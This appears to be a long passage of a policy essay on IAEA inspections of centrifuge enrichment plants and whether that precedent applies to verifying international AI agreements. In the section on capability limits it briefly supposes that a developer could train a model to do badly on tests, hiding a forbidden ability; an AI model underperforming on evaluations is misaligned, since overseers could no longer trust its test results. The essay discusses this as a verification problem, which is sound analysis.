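Part of the error came from their starting figure. They expected 20,000 SWU a year from the first cascade, but when the plant began commercial operation in January 2009, estimates for a single cascade were between 3,200 and 4,000 SWU a year. They may have mistaken the capacity of the first module, which has four cascades, for that of one cascade.

Their later figures were close to Brazil's own plans. World Nuclear News' *Brazil increases uranium enrichment capacity* describes a first stage of 115,000 SWU a year and a second that would bring the plant to 200,000. INB had expected the first stage to supply 60% of the fuel for the Angra 1 and 2 reactors by 2012. The ten cascades in place by the end of 2022 meet 70% of the needs of Angra 1 alone. Nuclear Engineering International's *Rosatom secures Brazilian uranium deal* notes that much of Brazil's uranium still goes abroad for enrichment.

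INB now plans a second phase of more than 30 cascades, according to World Nuclear News. At the present average of 5,000 SWU a year each, 30 new cascades and the existing ten would produce 200,000 SWU a year. The plant may therefore reach the size Milhollin and Palmer predicted, but many years later than they predicted.

Testing their forecast against these figures is somewhat circular, because the figures depend on the operator's reports, and Milhollin and Palmer were warning that the operator might understate its capacity. But a twelvefold shortfall is too large for underreporting to explain. INB would have had to hide most of the plant, and inspectors can count the cascades if they can see the pipes.

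### Thirteen visits for an even chance

Boyer and colleagues, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, calculated how often inspectors would have to visit to catch the operator in their 2006 example, who hides a fifth of the plant's capacity. The plant can produce 1,000 tonnes SWU a year, twenty times what Resende had reached by 2022.

The hidden fifth yields undeclared LEU containing 4.08 kg of uranium-235 a day, so producing a significant quantity, 75 kg of uranium-235, takes 19 days, rounded up. During that time, undeclared cylinders have to be connected at the feed and withdrawal stations, where an inspector could find them.

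They assume that the operator would not cheat during the annual stocktaking, which takes 14 days, because it knows inspectors will be there. That leaves 351 days. An inspector who arrives on a random one of these days has a chance of 19/351, or about 5.4%, of coming while the cylinders are connected. The chance of missing them on one visit is 1 − 19/351, and the chance of missing them on all of r visits is that number raised to the power r. The detection probability is therefore

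P = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

The IAEA would need 13 random visits a year to raise the probability above 50%. Twelve visits give 48.7% and 13 give 51.5%. Reaching 90% would take 42 visits.

The formula is valid only if the operator cannot predict the visits, leaves the cylinders connected for all 19 days and has no time to remove them once inspectors announce themselves. Inspectors also have to recognise an undeclared cylinder. Boyer and colleagues therefore wanted cameras and the mailbox as well as random visits.

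In 2006 the IAEA was making 17 to 21 visits a year, more than the 13 in the example, but they could not detect undeclared LEU production. Most were scheduled checks of declared material, and the operator knew the dates. The unannounced visits were to the cascade hall, to look for HEU, rather than to the stations. An inspector who happened to walk past an undeclared cylinder also had no up-to-date list to check it against.

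A small addition to the formula shows how much this matters. Let d be the chance that an inspector who comes on the right day recognises the violation:

P = 1 − (1 − d × 19/351)^r

Boyer and colleagues in effect set d at 1. If d were 0.5, thirteen visits would give a detection probability of 30%, and it would take 26 visits to pass 50%. If inspectors have no way to recognise the violation, d is zero and extra visits do not raise the probability of detection.

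The example assumes the operator makes one significant quantity and then stops. An operator who made four in a year would have undeclared cylinders connected for about 76 days, and thirteen visits would have a 96% chance of detecting them. Small plants are also easier to police. At a plant with a capacity of 50 tonnes SWU a year, which Resende reached in 2022, an operator secretly using a fifth of the capacity would need about a year of continuous work to make one significant quantity. Inspectors who knew what to look for would then find the undeclared cylinders on almost any random visit to the stations.

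### Random visits to the cascade hall

The same formula can give a rough idea of how well limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA) works against HEU production. The figures below are the chance that at least one visit in a 365-day year falls while signs of misuse are visible in the hall. They are only illustrative, and Boyer and colleagues did not calculate them.

| Random visits a year | Signs visible for 30 days | Signs visible for 7 days |
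|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 7% |
| 6 | 40% | 11% |
| 10 | 58% | 18% |
| 12 | 64% | 21% |

The Hexapartite participants expected 4 to 12 such visits a year, and in 2006 the IAEA was making 6 to 10. Even 12 visits a year give only a 64% chance of detecting misuse in the easier case, which few people would call "high confidence". Reaching 90% would take 27 visits a year.

These percentages are too high if inspectors sometimes overlook the signs, if the agreed route does not pass them, or if the operator can remove them in the two hours before it has to open the hall. They are too low because they leave out everything else that might expose the operator, such as environmental samples, cameras at the stations, or a request to enter the hall during a scheduled inspection. They are also valid only if the visits are independent of each other and of the operator's plans. An operator who learned that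 inspectors rarely came twice in the same month could wait for a visit and start the misuse the next day.

### How fast an operator could misuse a large plant

The visits have to be timely as well as frequent. Walker and Goldston, with their Princeton colleague Alexander Glaser, studied a plant of 4,000 tonnes SWU a year, four times the size that the Hexapartite participants had in mind. They estimated that an operator with some stored LEU could misuse one eighth of the plant to make 17 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a month. The preparations and the first significant quantity might take only days. They caution that such scenarios give only a qualitative sense of the timing.

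Even if the true rate were half as high, monthly checks would be too slow. Inspectors who came once a month might well discover the misuse, but by then the operator could have made enough material for several weapons. By the same formula, the IAEA would need about 36 random visits a year to have an even chance of arriving within a week of the misuse starting. That is three times the maximum the Hexapartite participants expected.

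Walker, Goldston and Glaser would rather have instruments that alert the IAEA when something looks wrong, so that inspectors can visit when needed. They consider short-notice visits a powerful deterrent, because the Director General can call the IAEA's Board together within hours if an operator refuses entry or inspectors find serious misuse. Cochran was less confident. He argued that a month is far too little time for diplomatic pressure to work, and not even enough for the IAEA's staff to write a report and the Board to take the matter to the UN Security Council.

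### What the panels hide

The panels interfere most with detecting HEU production, because an inspector could walk past a pipe or a small container hidden behind them. The panels therefore lower d in the formula, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Environmental sampling makes up for some of what inspectors at Resende cannot see. Miller wrote that it had dramatically improved confidence in the IAEA's ability to detect illicit HEU production. Operators find it hard to stop particles from escaping, and a panel that blocks an inspector's view will not necessarily contain them. But the samples have to go to a laboratory, so they may reveal HEU only after the operator has made it. Sampling also does little to detect surplus LEU, because its particles look like those from the plant's declared production.

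The panels make much less difference to detecting surplus LEU production, because the undeclared cylinders have to be at the feed and withdrawal stations, outside the cascade hall, unless the operator has built a hidden connection. In 2006 inspectors were poorly equipped to find cylinders at those stations, whether or not the plant had panels.

The panels do not affect how well inspectors can detect the diversion of declared uranium, because inspectors weigh and sample the cylinders outside the hall. Boyer and colleagues calculated that six random visits would give a 50% chance of finding a falsified cylinder if the operator kept each cylinder available for 32 days before feeding or shipping it. The holding time falls to 20 days with ten visits and 14 days with fourteen. An operator that wants fewer visits therefore has to accept slower deliveries, but does not have to reveal anything more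 about its centrifuges.

Giving inspectors an unrestricted view would not help against a government that decided to expel them and openly use its plant for weapons. Miller treats this as a separate risk. Everyone would know what had happened, but other governments might not be able to respond in time.

### Secret plants

Inspectors can check only the plants they know about. A state that wanted HEU might build a small undeclared plant instead of misusing its declared one. Miller explains that such a plant would be hard to find because centrifuges need much less electricity and space than gaseous diffusion. They also work under vacuum, so a leak mostly lets air in, and little uranium escapes for environmental monitoring to detect.

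Surplus LEU from a declared plant would make the secret plant harder to find, because a plant that starts with LEU can be much smaller than one that starts with natural uranium. Better checks at the declared plant would make the secret plant harder to supply with LEU, though they would not reveal it. The state might then have to build a larger plant and find a source of natural uranium for it, which would give the IAEA more to detect.

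Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, one of the IAEA's objectives is to detect undeclared nuclear material and activities anywhere in a state. The most favourable finding it can make is that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. This means that the IAEA has found no indications of diversion or undeclared activities, which does not rule them out. The IAEA could not reach that finding for Brazil even if INB removed every panel at Resende, because Brazil has no Additional Protocol.

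## Instruments that check the process without showing it

Even when panels hide the centrifuges, inspectors can find out what a plant is doing by measuring its uranium. They can detect gamma rays from uranium-235 through the wall of a pipe, collect uranium particles that settle on surfaces, and weigh cylinders as they empty and fill. Each measurement still reveals some sensitive information, and operators have accepted some measurements much more readily than others.

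### A portable monitor with a yes/no answer

Enrichment is the share of uranium that is uranium-235, so an instrument has to measure both the uranium-235 in a pipe and the total uranium. The cascade header enrichment monitor is a portable detector that inspectors place against a header pipe during a visit to the cascade hall. It counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits at one energy. To measure the total, it uses a cobalt-57 source to make all the uranium in the pipe give off X-rays, which it also counts.

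The monitor can therefore measure the actual enrichment level. *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes how inspectors used it at an American plant from December 1997 to October 1998 to check that the United States was diluting surplus HEU to LEU. They measured the enrichment in a pipe carrying HEU and in another carrying the LEU product. In centrifuge halls, however, inspectors typically use the monitor for the yes/no test from the Hexapartite talks, which shows only whether the enrichment is below 20%. The operator's secret is safe only if nobody can recover the measured enrichment from the instrument afterwards. The IAEA also has to be sure that nobody has altered the 20% limit.

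The test lets through anything below 20% and covers only one pipe at one moment. The measurement is also difficult because, as Laughter and colleagues explain, the gas pressure is extremely low and uranium deposits on the inside of the pipe add to the signal. Inspectors must also be able to follow the pipe by eye back to the cascade to know where the gas they measured came from.

Inspectors used the monitor for many years in Japan and the United Kingdom, though the British one became unreliable and went out of use in 2008. Friend reports that many delegates at Urenco's conference the following year found it cumbersome and thought the result hardly worth the effort. Others wanted to keep it but cool the detector electrically instead of with liquid nitrogen.

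### Monitors that stay on the pipe

Inspectors with a portable monitor can't use it to check what happens after they leave. The continuous enrichment monitor stays on the pipe and periodically sends a message to the IAEA in Vienna, so it could reveal HEU production between visits. For many years, such monitors measured the enrichment in 22 cascade product pipes in the United Kingdom. But each one covers only the pipe it is mounted on, and many of the delegates in 2009 thought the monitors were too expensive and their software too old.

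The IAEA's newer instrument, the on-line enrichment monitor, sits on the larger pipes that serve a whole group of cascades, which engineers call a unit. It counts the same gamma rays from uranium-235, but uses pressure and temperature to work out the total uranium, so it needs no radioactive source. At low pressure, the amount of gas in a given volume is proportional to its pressure divided by its absolute temperature. The enrichment is therefore

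x = k·G·T/p

where G is the gamma count from the gas, T the temperature, p the pressure and k a constant that technicians set when they calibrate the instrument. If the pressure and temperature stay the same and the count doubles, the enrichment has doubled.

The formula works only if G excludes gamma rays from deposits in the pipe. If deposits supplied a fifth of the count and nobody corrected for them, gas enriched to 4% would appear enriched to 5%. Analysts can estimate the deposits' contribution and subtract it, but this takes time and makes the result less certain.

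The monitor can still be very accurate. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helped develop the technology, tested an early version with Urenco. The presentation *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* reports an error normally below 1% of the measured value, or less than 0.05 percentage points for gas enriched to 4.5%. The monitor also detected changes in enrichment quickly, though some readings jumped.

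The IAEA announced on 16 January 2016 that it would use the on-line monitor to verify Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal. It installed the first one at the Natanz enrichment plant. A test for 20% enrichment would have been of little use there, because the deal limited Iran to a much lower level.

The IAEA has more control over this monitor than over most other sources of continuous data. Walker and Goldston describe housing the pressure sensors in a sealed enclosure that would show signs of tampering. Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues report in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (2016) that the IAEA added its standard physical and data security to the American prototypes. They also note that the monitor sits outside the cascade hall, so technicians can install and repair it without entering the hall.

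### Why flow is more sensitive than enrichment

Operators have more to fear from a measurement of flow than from a measurement of enrichment. Suppose that an observer knows the enrichment of the feed, product and tails, but not how fast any of them is moving. The two balances at the start of the first section give the share of the feed that becomes product:

P/F = (x(F) − x(W)) / (x(P) − x(W))

The plant uses 9.2 kg of natural uranium feed and 6.9 SWU to make each kilogram of product at 4.5% enrichment, with tails at 0.25%. An observer could calculate the same figures for any plant working at those enrichments, however good or poor its centrifuges were.

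If the observer also learns that one unit makes 200 kg of product a day, they can work out that the unit delivers about 1,380 SWU a day, or roughly 500,000 a year. If the unit contains 10,000 centrifuges, each delivers about 50 SWU a year, the figure a competitor would most want.

Inspectors can already work out much of this from the cylinders. Once they have checked a year's feed, product and tails, they can calculate the whole plant's output. Continuous flow data would add details such as how output changes when the operator adjusts the process and how often part of the plant fails.

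Moving the sensor from a single cascade to a unit of several cascades removes some of this detail. Walker and Goldston's example is a plant with eight units of ten cascades each. If one cascade stops, a sensor on that cascade's pipe shows it at once, while a sensor on the unit's pipe shows flow falling by about a tenth. An observer would also struggle to tell whether a new type of centrifuge in one cascade was outperforming an older type in the next. Anyone who knew the number of machines could still work out their average performance.

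The move also saves money, because monitoring the feed, product and tails of every unit in this plant would take 24 instruments, while monitoring those of every cascade would take 240.

But a monitor on a unit is easier to evade, because an operator could withdraw the product before it reached the monitor. Because of this drawback, which Friend acknowledges, inspectors still have to check the pipes between the cascades and the monitor. Mixing also weakens the signal. If nine cascades produced gas at 4.5% and a tenth produced gas at 20%, with equal flows, the combined stream would be at about 6%, so a yes/no test for 20% would be nearly useless on a unit's pipe. The limit would have to be just above the plant's declared maximum, which would also catch much of the enrichment between 5% and 20% that the present test allows.

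### Shared readings from the operator's scales

Many plants already weigh the cylinders continuously at the feed and withdrawal stations, using electronic scales called load cells. If the inspectorates received these readings automatically, they could count the cylinders the operator fed into the plant and compare the total with its declaration. This would help detect undeclared feed, which the Hexapartite rules did not deal with. The scales would still miss a cylinder that the operator connected somewhere else.

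With the scales and on-line enrichment monitors, inspectors could check two balances for each unit in near real time. The weight lost from the feed cylinders should match the weight gained by the product and tails cylinders, apart from the small amount of gas in the process. The same should be true of the uranium-235 alone. The operator would also benefit because, as Laughter and colleagues point out, a plant with scales at every station does not need to swap its cylinders for the annual inventory.

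Walker and Goldston note that detection would depend crucially on readings from the operator's scales, which the IAEA does not fully control. They would like the IAEA to have its own flow meters, under its own seals, beside the enrichment monitors. One possible design would measure the drop in pressure across a narrow point in the pipe, which is simple but requires work on the pipe. Another would fire pulses of neutrons into the gas and time how long the resulting fission products took to reach a detector downstream. This would leave the pipe intact but be much more complicated.

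Most of the delegates in 2009 were not interested in flow meters. They thought the meters were unnecessary or too intrusive, or said that scales could measure flow more easily. If scales can measure flow, replacing flow meters with them does not protect the secret, because anyone who sees a cylinder's weight change from hour to hour can calculate the flow. An operator could reveal less by sending the inspectorate only the number of cylinders fed, but the inspectorate would then have less data for checking the material balances.

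The inspectorates would have to authenticate any data the operator supplied. They could do so with an unattended station that weighs cylinders as they enter or leave the site and measures the neutrons they emit. The neutrons come mostly from reactions set off by uranium-234. Enrichment concentrates uranium-234 along with uranium-235, so the neutron measurement indicates how much uranium-235 is inside. Such a station could also let the operator ship product without waiting for an inspector. Developers were still working on the technology in 2016.

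### Swipe samples

Even in normal operation, tiny amounts of UF6 escape from a plant and leave particles behind. An inspector collects these particles in a swipe sample, by wiping a surface with a cloth and sealing the cloth in a bag. A laboratory can then measure the enrichment of individual particles. The IAEA takes many samples when it first inspects a plant, to establish what is normal there, and a smaller number at random afterwards.

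Swipes reveal nothing about a centrifuge's speed or efficiency, but they can reveal a plant's past as well as present activity. The operator also loses control of the sample when the inspector takes it away, although the national authority can ask for a duplicate to test for itself.

The delegates in 2009 agreed that swipe sampling was "invaluable, but not foolproof". A particle can travel on a shoe or a reused piece of equipment, so finding a trace of HEU somewhere does not prove that anyone made HEU there. To guard against contamination in the laboratory, the IAEA uses a network of laboratories that cross-check each other's results, according to the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*. Swipes also don't help much in detecting surplus LEU.

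### Declarations in a mailbox

The mailbox that Boyer and colleagues proposed holds an unalterable record of which cylinders are at which stations. It reveals less about the process than any of these monitors, because inspectors learn only about cylinders, most of which they would count anyway, and nothing about what happens between the feed and product stations.

The operator writes the mailbox entries, so a false one may go unnoticed until an inspector arrives at the right moment. Inspectors must also be able to tell cylinders apart. The delegates in 2009 agreed that the industry needed a single worldwide system of cylinder numbers, with permanent, machine-readable markings. They considered radio tags promising but not yet ready for routine use.

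Laughter and colleagues suggest connecting instruments to the mailbox so that it depends less on the operator. A monitor at the entrance to the stations could automatically record each cylinder's identity, weight and uranium-235 content.

### What the industry and inspectors said in 2009

Urenco held its conference from 30 November to 3 December 2009 to discuss and influence the future of safeguards at centrifuge plants. The 77 delegates came from 13 countries and included staff from eight enrichment plants and three inspectorates. Urenco chose whom to invite, and Friend, who wrote the summary, worked for the company. He reports that "many" or "some" delegates held a view but gives no numbers. However, officials from Euratom and the IAEA helped organize the conference, and the summary includes opinions that were inconvenient for operators.

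All the working groups agreed that the foundation of safeguards is sound accounts that inspectors verify. They also agreed that nothing can replace having inspectors on site, who can clear up misunderstandings and notice things no one had thought to measure. They said new techniques should first undergo full-scale trials at enrichment plants, with the inspectorates taking part.

The delegates disagreed about monitoring the process itself. Supporters said that measuring the flows into and out of the cascades would detect misuse more thoroughly. Opponents worried about cost, complexity and the loss of secrecy. Some delegates also argued that beyond a certain point it made no sense to watch a declared plant more closely, because a state under that much scrutiny would build a secret one instead.

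Sending data off site was equally contentious. It could save inspectors many trips, but many delegates thought it unwise to let people unknown to the host country see potentially sensitive data, especially since IAEA staff have no security clearances. Yet the continuous monitors in the United Kingdom were designed to send messages to Vienna. This suggests operators can accept transmission if the messages reveal little enough. An occasional message about enrichment is much less useful to a competitor than a continuous record of flow.

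Operators also feared false alarms. A monitor that wrongly indicated HEU could start an international dispute, and the operator might have to reveal a great deal to prove its innocence. Walker and Goldston, writing later from the inspectors' perspective, said that unattended instruments must have extraordinarily low false alarm rates and that the IAEA should install them only where it needs them.

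### Plants designed for inspection

An operator can avoid some of these conflicts by planning for inspections before building the plant. Laughter and colleagues recommend several measures that hide secrets without hiding the pipes or interrupting measurements.

Screens that show process data should switch off from a central point while inspectors are in the room. The instruments keep working, so the operator does not lose control of the process. Staff can put up temporary curtains or covers to hide sensitive equipment on the way to the feed and withdrawal stations. They should take centrifuge parts apart elsewhere, so that inspectors at the stations do not see an open machine.

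Pipes are more difficult, because inspectors need to see them. Designers should avoid running header pipes through closed spaces. Where they cannot, they should use panels that staff can easily remove and inspectors can seal, with a magnetic switch that sends an alert to the mailbox if someone opens one. The pipe behind the panel should be continuous, with no valve or other point where anyone could add or remove gas. Designers should also provide power and cable connections in case the IAEA wants to put a camera inside.

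As far as outsiders can tell, these panels are a better compromise than the ones at Resende. A seal shows whether anyone has been behind the panel since the last visit, and inspectors can ask to have the panel removed. The public does not know whether inspectors can do this at Resende. But removable panels suit a space that contains only pipes, because an operator with a secret machine behind the panel has a reason to refuse the request.

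### Monitors in use and the centre at Capenhurst

It is hard to tell which commercial plants have unattended enrichment monitors today. Lebrun and colleagues reported an initial installation of the on-line monitor in 2016 without naming the plant, and PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) names only Natanz. Prototypes have also run at other centrifuge plants, but a trial does not show that the IAEA relies on the instrument there. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine remote data transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates, but its list of new site-specific approaches included none for an enrichment plant.

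At Natanz, politics has mattered more than the quality of the instruments. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026). A monitor can reduce how often inspectors need to visit, but it depends on the government letting them install it, maintain it and investigate alarms.

The most visible recent investment is a centre at Urenco's Capenhurst site where developers can test verification equipment and inspectors can train. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, unveiled a plaque for it in August 2024. Urenco owns the centre and set it up with the IAEA and the British, Dutch, German and American governments. It occupies a decommissioned centrifuge plant and was due to be fully operational in 2025, according to Urenco's *Centre of excellence for non-proliferation and safeguards announced* (2024).

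The centre could provide the realistic trials that delegates had asked for in 2009, without interrupting production. It could also make training easier. The IAEA asked in 2008 to train inspectors in Capenhurst's working cascade halls, and its course on unannounced visits has since rotated between Urenco's plants at Capenhurst, Almelo and Gronau. In a decommissioned plant, inspectors can practise without seeing a current production line, though even old centrifuge technology must be kept from weapons programmes.

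The first known equipment test at the centre concerns the problem of deposits in pipes. PNNL has built a successor to the on-line monitor that uses two sets of openings, called collimators, to restrict which gamma rays reach its detectors. Each set admits a different mixture of rays from the gas and from the deposits. If g is the signal from the gas and d the signal from the deposits, the two counts are

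C₁ = a₁·g + b₁·d

C₂ = a₂·g + b₂·d

Calibration supplies the constants a and b, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. The instrument can then calculate g directly, so a specialist doesn't have to estimate the deposits later. It weighs less than 30 pounds (14 kg), about half as much as the present monitor. The PNNL team visited Capenhurst in August 2025, but as of January 2026 the tests had not yet been run. They were expected to take months because deposits need time to build up in the pipes.

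## Whether the centrifuge precedent carries over to AI secrets

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, has more kinds of secrets than an enrichment company, and most of them are information rather than machinery. If governments sent inspectors, it would want to protect at least five things.

| Secret | Who would gain from it | How easily they could copy it |
|---|---|---|
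| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Rival companies, foreign governments and criminals with enough chips to run the model | Completely, as a file |
| Training methods, including the code and the lessons of failed experiments | Rivals with the chips to train their own models | An engineer can remember the main idea, and the code is a small file |
| Training data | Rivals, and people who suspect the developer of using their work without permission | The full collection is bulky, but a list of its sources is short |
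| Customer data, such as users' questions and documents | Customers' competitors and foreign intelligence services | As files, and a single page can do harm |
| Cluster design, the way the developer connects, powers and cools its chips | Rivals building data centres, and saboteurs | Partly by looking, but building a copy takes the same chips and a great deal of money |

Among AI secrets, cluster design is the most like a centrifuge, because a visitor who understood it would still have to build it. Customer data has no real counterpart at an enrichment plant. It belongs to other people, so a developer cannot simply agree to show it to inspectors.

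AI developers' security was weak when inspections first became a serious topic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal hackers and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved since then, but insiders are still a danger. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Like A.Q. Khan, he had access through his work rather than through an inspection.

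### Imitation through a model's answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that the student's owner can then offer similar capabilities without paying to develop them. Enrichers do not have this problem, because nobody can work out how to build a centrifuge by analysing the uranium it produces.

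In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, and Moonshot also tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

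On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

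These claims come from the companies' competitors and a rival government, and the volume of traffic does not show how much the student models improved. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method when developers apply it to their own models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubted that the abilities of distilled models would last. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that distillation does not transfer a model's weights, but also that researchers have recovered parts of commercial models by querying them.

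Still, the accusations suggest that inspectors' test questions would add little risk for a model the developer already sells access to. Such a model shows its answers to millions of strangers, and an inspector who asked it 10,000 test questions would collect less than a thousandth of what Anthropic says the three companies took. This comparison offers no reassurance about unreleased models or about the weights of any model.

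### Supporters and sceptics of the nuclear precedent

Mauricio Baker made an early and detailed case for learning from nuclear inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), doing most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He reviewed missile treaties, test bans and the inspection of civil nuclear plants, and concluded that, with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. Researchers would first have to develop secure ways to check AI chips without exposing private information. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend later, much as the IAEA began with small reactors.

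Baker pointed out that states had accepted cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuge designs, and that the United States and Russia had let each other's inspectors count warheads under soft covers. But he noted that nuclear inspectors had never had to check what a computer was doing. He thought it was unclear whether inspectors could verify AI agreements while seeing as little valuable research as they do at nuclear sites.

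Two years later he returned to the subject with colleagues at RAND and elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from an IAEA framework and adapted it into four tasks:

- to check that declared models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims;
- to check that those models, and the data and code behind them, comply with the rules;
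- to check that known data centres do no undeclared work;
- to check that nobody has a large hidden data centre.

They describe six "layers" of verification that could each do all of this, from features built into chips to interviews with staff. They also warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attempt to defeat them.

Other supporters are more confident. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA's system a "vital role model" because it combines inspections, cameras, sampling and satellite images. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with its own inspectors, though he wants pilot projects to establish that the inspectors would not spread secrets. Some critics object that AI is intangible software, but he replies that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, and that governments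 can monitor a training run much as they monitor enrichment.

Two papers from 2026 make the sceptical case. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that AI capabilities have no equivalent, so an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution without the measurements it relies on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* likewise stresses that experts can check nuclear measurements against objective standards, whereas attempts to explain the inner workings of AI models have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

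Supporters and sceptics disagree partly because they are considering different rules. Supporters are mostly thinking of rules on computing power, which is physical, while sceptics are thinking of rules on what models can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes a middle position, treating the IAEA as a useful source of lessons with significant limits.

Enrichment plants play only a small part in this debate. Baker uses centrifuges as an example of a secret that survived inspection, and Belfield draws a brief analogy to enrichment. The sceptics' example of counting centrifuges is awkward because commercial enrichers try to hide how many they have. Still, the bargain over cascade halls is the closest nuclear precedent for inspecting a company without taking its technology.

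### The argument in five premises

Anyone who wants to apply that bargain to AI has to accept five premises, which held well enough for enrichment in 1983:

1. Inspectors can judge compliance from signs outside the secret part.
2. Something countable crosses the boundary of the secret part, as uranium does.
3. A brief, restricted look does not give the secret away.
4. The remaining chance of undetected cheating is tolerable.
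5. The few holders of the technology, and their governments, want a common rule.

### Signs outside the secret part

In a cascade hall, inspectors can check for HEU production by looking at the pipes, without opening a machine.

Governments could also learn some useful things about a data centre from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists heat, electricity use, chip imports and large payments among the clues they could use to find an undeclared one. An operator could hide some of these clues by building underground or next to a power station. At a declared site, inspectors could walk in and count the chips, and neither the count nor the outside clues would reveal any weights or code.

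It is much harder to tell from such signs what the chips are doing. An operator can use the same chips and cabling to answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next. Power use and network traffic may differ between the two, but a change in either is weaker evidence than an extra pipe. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect unauthorized training. The premise therefore holds for a limit on the size of data centres, but only partly for a limit on their use.

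### Counting chips and computing time

Baker and colleagues' equivalent of a uranium balance is "compute accounting". Inspectors estimate how much calculation a cluster could have done and check whether the declared jobs add up to that amount. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. The total for a cluster is

C = N × R × t × u

where N is the number of chips, R the maximum number of operations each can perform per second, t the time in seconds, and u the share of that maximum the cluster achieves in practice, known as utilization.

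Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and declares a utilization of 40%. The declared total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors can count the chips and look up their speed, but they have to estimate the utilization. If it was really 50%, the developer left another 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations undeclared, a fifth of the true total.

An enrichment operator can cheat in the same way by understating the capacity of its centrifuges, and the IAEA has never fully solved that problem. For AI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and the hidden fifth would be enough for a run almost eight times that size. Baker and colleagues list estimating utilization as an open research problem.

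Uranium is easier to account for than computing time because it is conserved, and inspectors who doubt a figure can weigh the cylinder again. Computing time is gone once the developer has used it, so inspectors need a record made at the time. Data crosses the boundary of a data centre, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to fingerprint all of it, so that the developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. But the amount of traffic is a poor measure of the amount of work done inside. Tallying data the way inspectors tally uranium would not reveal theft either, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

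A limit on AI training would also be less stable than the limit for uranium. The IAEA's 25 kg of uranium-235 reflects roughly what a bomb requires, which changes slowly if at all. In AI, better methods let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues admit that this would weaken their thresholds, so they would also restrict some research. Inspectors would then have to look into training methods, which are what developers most want to keep from competitors.

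Chips have one advantage over uranium for inspectors, because few companies can make them. Belfield writes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59. Inspectors could therefore start their count at the factory. The second premise is thus largely true of chips, but it is less true of computing time and false of data.

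### Why limits on ability are harder to check

Governments may care more about what a model can do than about how much computing its developer uses. They might forbid the release of any model that can break into well-protected computer networks. To check such a rule, inspectors have to test the model itself, so they can't stay outside the part the developer keeps secret.

The tests are also better at showing that a model has a forbidden ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into the test network clearly has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions, the developer may have trained it to do badly on tests, or a little further training might bring the ability out. An instrument that measures the enrichment of gas in a pipe has errors, but it can show either that the gas is above 20% or that it is below.

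Inspectors would also need proof that the model they tested is the one the developer uses. Even with that proof, they would depend on the quality of the tests, and this is where the sceptics' case is strongest. Baker and colleagues describe the tests as limited, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that verifying capabilities, unlike verifying physical quantities, requires an inspector as capable as the people being inspected.

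A limit on training computing avoids most of these difficulties, but it is only a rough guide to danger, since a model trained below the limit may be dangerous and one trained above it harmless. Enrichment inspectors have an unusual advantage because they can measure the share of uranium-235, which is what makes the material useful for a weapon.

### A glimpse of a machine and a copied file

Someone who glimpses a centrifuge still cannot build one, and a visitor to a data centre would learn even less about a model, because looking at servers does not reveal its weights. Cluster design is easier to see, but the operator could cover the cables or choose the visitor's route, as operators of enrichment plants do.

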